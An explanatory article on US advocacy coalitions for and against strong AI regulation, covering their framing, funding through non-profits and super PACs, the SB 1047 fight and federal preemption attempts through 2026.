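# Advocacy Coalitions on AI Risk: How Supporters and Opponents of Strong Regulation Frame the Debate and Attack Each Other's Credibility

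## Who the parties are and what they dispute

Advocacy coalitions on AI risk are alliances of companies, charities, trade associations, unions, donors and academics that campaign over how strictly governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence. They argue mainly about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which only a few firms can afford to train. The current round of campaigning began with open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the number of signatories at over 30,000. Campaigners then turned to bills in state legislatures and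 Congress, and by 2026 to elections, where they spent tens of millions of dollars. Most of the documented money and conflict is in the United States.

Supporters of strong rules want binding safety duties on AI developers. Their proposals range from transparency and testing laws to an international halt to development, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, supports. Opponents want light federal rules or none, and usually want Congress to override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one of the best-known opponents. A third group, the present-harm critics, puts discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power first and distrusts talk of extinction. It includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021.

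AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53, California's 2025 bill on transparency for frontier models, while several industry trade associations opposed it or demanded amendments.

Other supporters of regulation joined later, for their own reasons. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, has pressed for limits on chatbots that minors use. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign a frontier-model bill in 2024. Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist and former chief strategist to Donald Trump, fought a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A parent alarmed by a chatbot companion or an actor who fears a digital double can support regulation without holding any view about superintelligence.

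In legal terms, the parties dispute what a frontier developer must do before it trains or releases a model, who is liable if the model contributes to a disaster, and whether states or Congress should decide. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that SAG-AFTRA backed and the governor vetoed, raised all three questions. Most state AI bills had dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that SB 1047 instead addressed the development process, requiring measures before training and before deployment to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected in its position statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the bill would make developers "guarantee" that their models never caused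 certain harms or face significant liability, though the final text required developers to take reasonable care.

### Why "two sides" is a simplification

According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, more than 150 organisations and individuals took a position on the California bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally from a state Senate analysis. The tally gives a small start-up the same weight as a union with 100,000 members. It also records only support or opposition, so it doesn't show that people on the same side may disagree about nearly everything else.

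Bristow and colleagues examined one of these hidden disagreements, between people who all think AI needs restraint. In the stereotype they describe, an "Ethics" camp cares about bias and inequality, attributes them to society, and regards the excitement about AI as hype. An "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem of controlling machines, and believes the excitement. They find that the groups really do differ in how likely they think it is that developers will build autonomous systems nobody can control. People who put the chance near zero will naturally find emergency measures disproportionate, and may start to doubt the good faith of anyone who proposes them. But both groups tend to think that competitive pressure and weak accountability lead technology companies to neglect their responsibilities, and they tend to support many of the same policies.

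The stereotypes leave out many people, including open-source developers, security specialists, investors and researchers outside rich countries. They also leave out people who mix the positions. Both the left and the right include some people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and some who do not. Bristow and colleagues argue from documents and examples, not a survey, so they show that these positions exist but not how many people hold each.

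Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) added the opponents of regulation to the comparison in *The Stories We Govern By*. They took one manifesto-like text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR and asked of each what future it describes, whom it credits or blames in the present order, what it takes technology to be, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
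|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligence with goals of its own disempowers or kills humanity | Growth and abundance, perhaps beyond Earth | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| Present order | Laboratories do not treat the danger seriously | Builders and markets bring progress; regulators and sceptics obstruct it | Market demand and hype steer research; affected communities should share control |
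| Technology | Capable of great progress, until AI takes over the research | The answer to every material problem | Political, never neutral; not building is sometimes right |
| Room for choice | A narrow window for a global "off switch" | Freedom for entrepreneurs and markets | Community resistance and a shift of power over research |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that the three texts, despite their differences, all present the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. They call this "deterministic," which slightly overstates the point. A warning that disaster will follow unless governments act is conditional, so people can still change the outcome by acting. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this when they mention MIRI's window for intervention. The weaker claim that each text treats only one family of remedies as respectable still holds.

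One text per camp is also a small sample. MIRI's demand for a halt goes well beyond what many backers of transparency laws want, and plenty of business groups that lobby against state bills would not endorse Andreessen's manifesto. The table describes three poles, and most of the organisations in this dispute fall somewhere between them.

### What holds a coalition together

Political scientists have a standard tool for describing this sort of conflict, the advocacy coalition framework. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised it in the 1980s for disputes that combine conflicting goals, contested technical evidence and several levels of government. They start from the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory, and the people who regularly try to influence policy there, including researchers and journalists as well as officials and lobbyists.

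These people hold beliefs at three levels, according to Sabatier and Weible (2007) in *Theories of the Policy Process*. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, the ranking of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to a whole policy subsystem. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should have authority, and they are also hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as a programme's detailed rules or budget, and change more easily in response to evidence.

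Judging from the text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, MIRI's deep beliefs are that human survival matters more than growth or strategic advantage, and that governments may overrule markets to protect it. Its policy core is the claim that misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity and that the remedy is coordinated international control. Secondary positions would cover the details of that control, such as how much computing power a training run may use before the rules apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This sorting is an inference, since MIRI does not describe itself in these terms. The levels are useful because MIRI could accept a different threshold and remain the same organisation, but it would lose the reason for its campaign if it came to believe that superintelligence would be safe by default.

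In the framework, members of a coalition must hold similar policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Coordination can be strong, as when groups draw up and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when one group watches what its allies do and adjusts. Sabatier and Weible name six resources that coalitions use to compete: legal authority, public opinion, information, people they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. Money matters partly because it buys some of the others. A rich coalition can pay for think tanks, candidates and advertising, while a poor one relies on volunteers.

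An earlier study by the same pair found that recreational and commercial fishers all opposed marine reserves in California, but disagreed about what was causing the problem and coordinated in separate clusters within one coalition. Bannon and Common Sense Media, newer allies of AI regulation, may have a similar relationship with the groups that fear extinction. They agree on an important question, that states should remain free to legislate, but differ on what the problem is. Whether they are members of the same coalition or allies of convenience depends on how much they coordinate.

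The framework also helps explain why opponents attack each other's character. People interpret new information through their existing beliefs, so rival coalitions draw opposite lessons from the same evidence and each suspects the other of dishonesty. People also remember defeats better than victories. These tendencies produce the "devil shift", in which people see their opponents as "less trustworthy, more evil, and more powerful than they probably are". This view makes joining forces look more worthwhile, draws allies closer and reduces contact with the other side, so the exaggeration goes uncorrected. This is a good reason to discount what either camp in the AI dispute says about the other's wealth and motives, but not to dismiss the charges without examining them, since some opponents are rich and some do hide things.

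Researchers have tested the framework widely, and *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) reports mixed results for some of its central predictions. One is that alliances and oppositions stay fairly stable for a decade or so. They did in some studies, but in others members defected. Another prediction is that leaders of groups with a cause have less freedom in the positions they express than leaders of groups with an economic interest. If so, a trade association should find it easier than MIRI to settle for an amended AI bill.

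AI policy is also young for a theory meant to explain change over decades. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied US state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and found that AI had no settled coalitions, no agreed definition of the problem and no obvious institutional home. Legislators of both parties could cooperate because they did not yet have party positions to follow. Sponsors could also place an AI bill in whichever existing policy field offered the easiest passage, which the paper calls "subsystem shopping". This openness narrowed as lobbying became better coordinated and proposals moved from setting up study groups towards imposing obligations. Only 129 legislative offices responded to the survey, about 2% of those invited, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, which favours examples of compromise. But the trend fits later events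 and suggests that today's AI coalitions are recent and may be temporary.

### Frames

Coalitions fight over how people see a problem as well as over votes. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the most widely used account of how they do this. Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

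The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. 72% of participants chose the certain programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22% of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die.

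Sociologists who study protest movements ask how a frame gets people to act. Robert Benford and David Snow divided framing into three tasks, which EBSCO's *Framing Theory* summarises as diagnosing a problem, setting out a solution and encouraging people to take part. Entman's list has no counterpart to the third task, which may matter most for a campaign.

The 2023 pause letter did all of this in about a page. It defined the problem as AI that its own makers could not understand or control, and the cause as a race between laboratories. Its moral judgment was that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone. It proposed a six-month pause as the remedy and invited readers to sign. Present-harm critics answered that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and left out damage the industry was already doing. In Entman's account, what a frame leaves out may guide an audience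 as much as what it includes.

Scholars call such exchanges framing contests. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts and held 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three main debates, about how developers create AI, whether to regard it as a tool or a kind of mind, and how to use it. The choice between slowing down and speeding up was central to the third. They draw on a model by the management scholar Sarah Kaplan, in which rivals contest the legitimacy of both a frame and its proponents. On this view, an accusation about someone's funding is part of the same contest as an argument about risk. Neither is certain to work, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any of its readers.

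### Who can see the money

A group's legal form largely determines whether the public can check accusations about its funding. American campaigners mostly use three forms, two of which are named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donations to it are tax-deductible, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" non-profit, which may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary activity. It does not have to publish its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

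Suppose an investor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) in March 2026, and follow one dollar of it.

1. **The gift.** The public sees nothing at the time. The non-profit's tax return will later show its total income, with no donor's name. With the usual extension, a group that keeps calendar-year accounts can file that return as late as November 2027, a year after the election.
2. **The transfer.** In June the non-profit passes the dollar to a super PAC, as part of a larger contribution. The super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, so its next report lists the non-profit, the date and the amount. The investor's name does not appear.
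3. **The advertisement.** In September the super PAC spends the dollar on a television spot about a candidate for Congress. It must report large purchases of this kind within 48 hours, and the spot must say who paid for it. Viewers read the name of the super PAC.

Anyone can therefore trace the dollar from the ad back to the non-profit, but no further. If the investor had given directly to the super PAC, the investor's name would have appeared in its next regular report. Even then, a gift that arrives in the last weeks before an election may not be disclosed until after the vote. Federal law forbids contributions in another person's name, so an investor who instructs the non-profit to pass the money on takes a legal risk, but a general gift to a group that happens to support super PACs is much harder to challenge.

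"Dark money" is election or lobbying money whose original source the public cannot see. This gap in disclosure is usually lawful, and campaigners on either side of the AI dispute can use it. A front group presents itself as independent, but another party sets it up, pays for it or directs it to serve that party's interests. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means presenting a campaign as spontaneous or independent while hiding who organises or pays for it.

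People often use "dark money" and "astroturfing" interchangeably, but the two charges need different proof. A non-profit with secret donors may have thousands of genuine members who wrote its platform themselves. A group may also name every donor in a little-read public filing and still pose as a gathering of worried parents in its advertisements. A missing donor list shows only that the group could legally withhold it. To prove astroturfing, an accuser needs evidence of who organised or paid for the campaign, and of what the campaign told the public about them.

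## How the campaigns for strong AI rules were built and paid for

The groups that campaign for strong rules grew out of a small research field, and for years their donors funded little besides research. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for grants to scientists working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's largest funder. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was another steady donor. Much of this giving came out of effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to work out where money does the most good. Many of them chose to focus on preventing an AI catastrophe.

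In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tokens worth about $665 million, which provided the larger budget it needed for political work. By early 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, so FLI also had an audience.

### The two letters of 2023

FLI published its pause letter in March 2023. The signatories wanted laboratories to pause voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed, as did Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

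The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research non-profit that began in 2022 with large grants from Open Philanthropy, published a much shorter text in May, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. In Entman's terms, the sentence defined a problem but left out its cause and remedy. That is probably why the executives could sign it, since it did not oblige them to stop doing anything. But it gave campaigners an admission from the industry that the danger was serious, which they have quoted ever since.

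### Lobbyists and protesters

CAIS's one-sentence statement on AI risk proposed no law, but CAIS also set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's co-sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. Another co-sponsor was Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, while she was in high school, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Encode still works on present harms like this one, but now also works on catastrophic risk. It supports transparency and liability laws and protections for children, and it opposes preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. Its funders have included FLI and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Encode co-sponsored the narrower SB 53, which became law in 2025.

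Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does similar work in Washington. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, has led it since its public launch in early 2024. It lobbies for testing and disclosure by frontier developers, for chip export controls, and against preemption. ARI is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors.

ControlAI and PauseAI ask for much more. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti started in London in 2023, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and put binding rules on the most powerful systems short of it. Its staff brief legislators one at a time, then ask them to sign a public statement. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. Tallinn is among ControlAI's backers. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI in the spring of 2023. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop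 the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has a democratic say. It runs on volunteers, individual donations and small grants.

### Attempts to widen the coalition

In October 2025 FLI tried again with a text that people of almost any politics could accept. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 800 people had signed at its launch, and more than 100,000 had by the end of the year. They included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement attracted such a wide range of people because its demand was narrow.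 FLI no longer asked for a six-month pause, and the prohibition would cover only a technology that nobody has built, so signatories could keep using and even selling today's systems. They may not be able to agree on a bill. FLI and its allies have since tried to build a fuller common platform in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

Two appeals in 2026 came from inside the industry. One was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July. Unlike celebrities, these employees have their income at stake, because they are asking their own managers to go slower.

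Amodei used nearly the same phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". The essay marks a change in Amodei's position, since in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. Most of what he now proposes depends on agreements that do not yet exist, and the only firm promise in the essay is voluntary.

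Despite Altman's agreement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the chief donors to Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network opposing strong rules.

### The electoral arm

Leading the Future began in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network started some months later to counter it. Carson founded the rival with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The pair first set up a non-profit and two super PACs, one for each party's candidates, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. A third super PAC, which can support either party, completed the network.

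On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to the non-profit Public First Action. The first two advertisements, neither of them about extinction, came out the same day. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* describes one that praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, then running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety. The other backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for wanting to keep advanced chips away from China.

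In this network, Public First Action is the non-profit and Public First is a super PAC. The table uses Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which republishes federal filings, for two of the super PACs. It uses Citation Needed's *Public First* for the third.

| Body | What it does | Money raised | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) | Policy work, issue advertising, grants to the super PACs | Over $80 million by June 2026, by its own count | Anthropic ($20 million by then, $40 million by July); the rest mostly undisclosed |
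| Public First, a super PAC | Passes money to its sister PACs | $4.91 million by 30 September | Anthropic staff ($3.15 million), Public First Action ($1 million), others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Supports Democrats; Carson leads it | $20.74 million by 30 September | Public First Action ($15.4 million), Public First ($4.05 million), others |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Supports Republicans; Stewart leads it | $5.1 million, an incomplete total | Public First Action and individuals |

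Adding up the third column could count the same dollar three times. Public First Action, for example, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which spent nothing on advertisements and passed on nearly all its money. The total for Defending Our Values must be too low, because Citation Needed also records that the group spent $7.4 million.

The lead super PAC had a narrow donor base. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it took in $3.41 million between April and June and passed on $3.3 million. Six Anthropic employees supplied about 92% of the receipts. Amodei gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $100 less. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $400,000. The other itemised donors that quarter were one employee each of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the whole year, Transformer also lists $500,000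 from Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

### What Anthropic's money may pay for

For two months most reporters assumed that Anthropic's $20 million would buy election advertising. In April the AI politics publication Transformer revealed in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that the company had barred its gift from that use. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Neither the company nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding probably helped the network, because the network looked like a match for Leading the Future and could reassure politicians without spending anything.

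The restriction still allows some advertisements that praise politicians, because an advertisement can count as education if it does not tell anyone how to vote. Public First Action, for example, ran one that told voters New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urged them to call him about AI safeguards.

A donation that can't be spent on elections can also raise the amount a group may spend on them. Campaigning may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which lawyers usually interpret as a limit of just under half its spending. Suppose a group has $60 million in unrestricted donations, so it can spend a little under $30 million on elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, its total spending rises to $100 million and its election limit to almost $50 million, all of it paid from the unrestricted donations. This example is hypothetical, and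 there is no evidence that Public First Action planned its budget this way. Transformer thought the group might have to stay well below half.

Those other donors are mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* estimated that at least $5.5 million of their money had reached the super PACs by April, and later filings raise the total to at least $16.4 million by the end of September. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X contributed, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

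### A quarter or a half?

Published accounts disagree about how much of the network's funding came from Anthropic. On 30 June Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, which would put its share at about a quarter. At the end of September Scripps News reported that the group had raised $80 million and that Anthropic had supplied half.

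The difference comes mainly from the dates. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It stated that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election. Scripps News seems to have compared Anthropic's July total with the group's June total of $80 million. If the new gift came on top of that $80 million, the group had raised at least $100 million by late July, and Anthropic's share was at most 40%. Any donations from others since then would lower that share.

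Anthropic may still have given half of the money if the $20 million that arrived in the last days of June was the $20 million gift it announced three weeks later. In that case, the company had given $40 million of the $80 million total. An anonymous source told Axios that the two were not the same money, and no public filing can settle the question. A later figure gives some support to the lower estimate of Anthropic's share. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had, by its own count, spent more than $63 million promoting candidates. If none of that came from Anthropic, the network must have raised over $103 million in all. But this is also the group's own number, and it may include issue advertising that Anthropic's gifts could lawfully pay for.

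The best estimate is therefore a quarter in June and somewhat under 40% after July. Citation Needed described the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That description fits the Public First super PAC better than the non-profit, because Anthropic's staff supplied nearly two-thirds of the super PAC's money.

Some observers think the exact share matters little. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz in a small set of donors who have given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. The Center, which works for stricter campaign finance law, objects to companies buying influence over their own regulation, whichever rules they favour. Leading the Future still has much more election money than the three Public First super PACs. At the end of June it held $31.5 million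 in cash and they held about $2.1 million in total, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded in June 2026, competes with both networks. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it at its launch as a $5 million fund of tech workers and unions. The PAC reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so the $5 million was probably a budget or pledges. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its funders as AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The PAC calls for strong safety rules and workers' rights, and wants to stop AI billionaires from buying elections.

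Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, puts Guardrails Alliance in a different faction from Public First. Public First's backers fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they spend most of their money helping candidates of either party who support rules. The people behind Guardrails Alliance are more concerned about who controls AI, and they spend mostly to punish candidates. In October its sister group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates in a letter that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would meet "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance opened its campaign against both Democrats and Republicans with AI industry backing in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

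Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeded completely, candidates would have reason to refuse help from Public First, which is funded largely from the salaries and shares of people who build AI. Guardrails Alliance would also have to explain its own donors from the industry. So far the two groups have attacked the same opponents and have not addressed this conflict.

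Smaller funds have joined them. Gage lists You Can Push Back, backed by Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

### Halt or transparency

The oldest dispute among supporters of strong rules is about how much to ask for, and it began with the pause letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that he refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

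Campaigners for a halt say that modest demands undermine the cause's credibility. They argue that if a technology may kill everyone, a law requiring its makers to publish a safety plan looks absurd, and legislators told that such a law would be a success will conclude that the danger is small. They also worry that transparency laws let politicians think they have dealt with the problem while the race continues. PauseAI has protested outside the offices of both OpenAI and Anthropic because it believes that developers who warn about the race are still taking part in it.

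People who work for transparency laws answer that no legislature would pass a halt at present. A halt would require agreement between the United States and China, and an inspection system that no one has yet built. They say that asking for one lets opponents describe everyone who wants regulation as an extremist, and scares off the moderate legislators whose votes a bill needs. They can point to California, where the far-reaching SB 1047 failed and SB 53, which mainly required disclosure, passed a year later. Amodei made a related argument in January, that legislators should begin with transparency and add stricter rules as evidence of danger accumulated.

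Both arguments are predictions about how other people react. Researchers on social movements have found that radical groups can either help or harm the moderates in their movement, which they call the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the money that American civil rights groups received between 1957 and 1970, and found that outside donors gave more to the moderate organisations as radical ones became prominent. In other movements, the radicals have discredited everybody. Nobody seems to have measured which effect radical groups are having in the AI debate.

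The positions have moved closer, though none of this is settled. In its July statement, Anthropic called transparency alone "insufficient" and asked for independent testing, civil penalties and, eventually, a way for governments to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The company cited the speed of technical progress and did not mention pressure from campaigners. Its proposals go well beyond what SB 53 requires. MIRI and PauseAI would still find them too weak, because governments could slow or block a model's deployment only after a company had trained it, and both groups want to stop the training.

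## How the campaigns against strong AI rules were built and paid for

Opponents of strong rules had little need for a standing campaign until a strong bill came close to becoming law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It went through ten major revisions before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). The argument over the bill made both coalitions visible for the first time.

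### SB 1047

The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any such model under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held its developer liable. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the rules.

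The bill's co-sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and an economic justice group called Economic Security California Action. Unions supported it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Musk. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it stopped short of endorsing the bill.

Google and Meta joined CalChamber in opposing the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which wrote to Wiener that it would hinder investment, weaken America's lead and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. The division did not follow party lines. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Incorporating elsewhere would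 have done little to help companies avoid the bill, which also covered those that did business in the state.

OpenAI opposed the bill, though at least one published table lists it as a supporter. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August with a subject line ending in "OPPOSE". The confusion may come from a sentence in which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, expressed support for "the intent behind some of its provisions". His objection was mainly about jurisdiction. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, so federal agencies should deal with them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

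Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the bill but not to the safety plans or the off switch. As alternatives, Kwon named three far milder bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They dealt with the government's new AI Safety Institute, access to research resources, and education, and none would have required a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

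Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that overlapped little with OpenAI's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to defining dangerous models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public would have a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. A law based on how people use AI might satisfy both objections, even though the first is a reason for a wider law and the second for a narrower one.

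He agreed with Wiener on jurisdiction, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Neither statement shows how much the industry's lobbying influenced him, though he noted near the top of the message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

### The attempts at preemption

The veto protected developers in one state for one session, while a federal law overriding the states would protect them everywhere. Opponents of strong rules nearly got such a law in 2025. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the moratorium, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. In July the Senate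 voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were offering colleagues new language, which would probably be added to the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill in December without that language.

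Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Governors of both parties objected, including Newsom and Ron DeSantis of Florida. DeSantis argued that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He was right about the law, since only Congress and the courts can set aside a state statute, but the order could make such laws expensive to keep.

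The federal effort to override state AI laws moved slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but months later the Commerce review had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House published a four-page legislative framework, in which it asked Congress for a single national standard and favored existing agencies over a new AI regulator. The framework was not binding and did not preempt any state laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

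Even so, one state weakened its rules. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, and both Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had asked for revisions since the day he signed the original.

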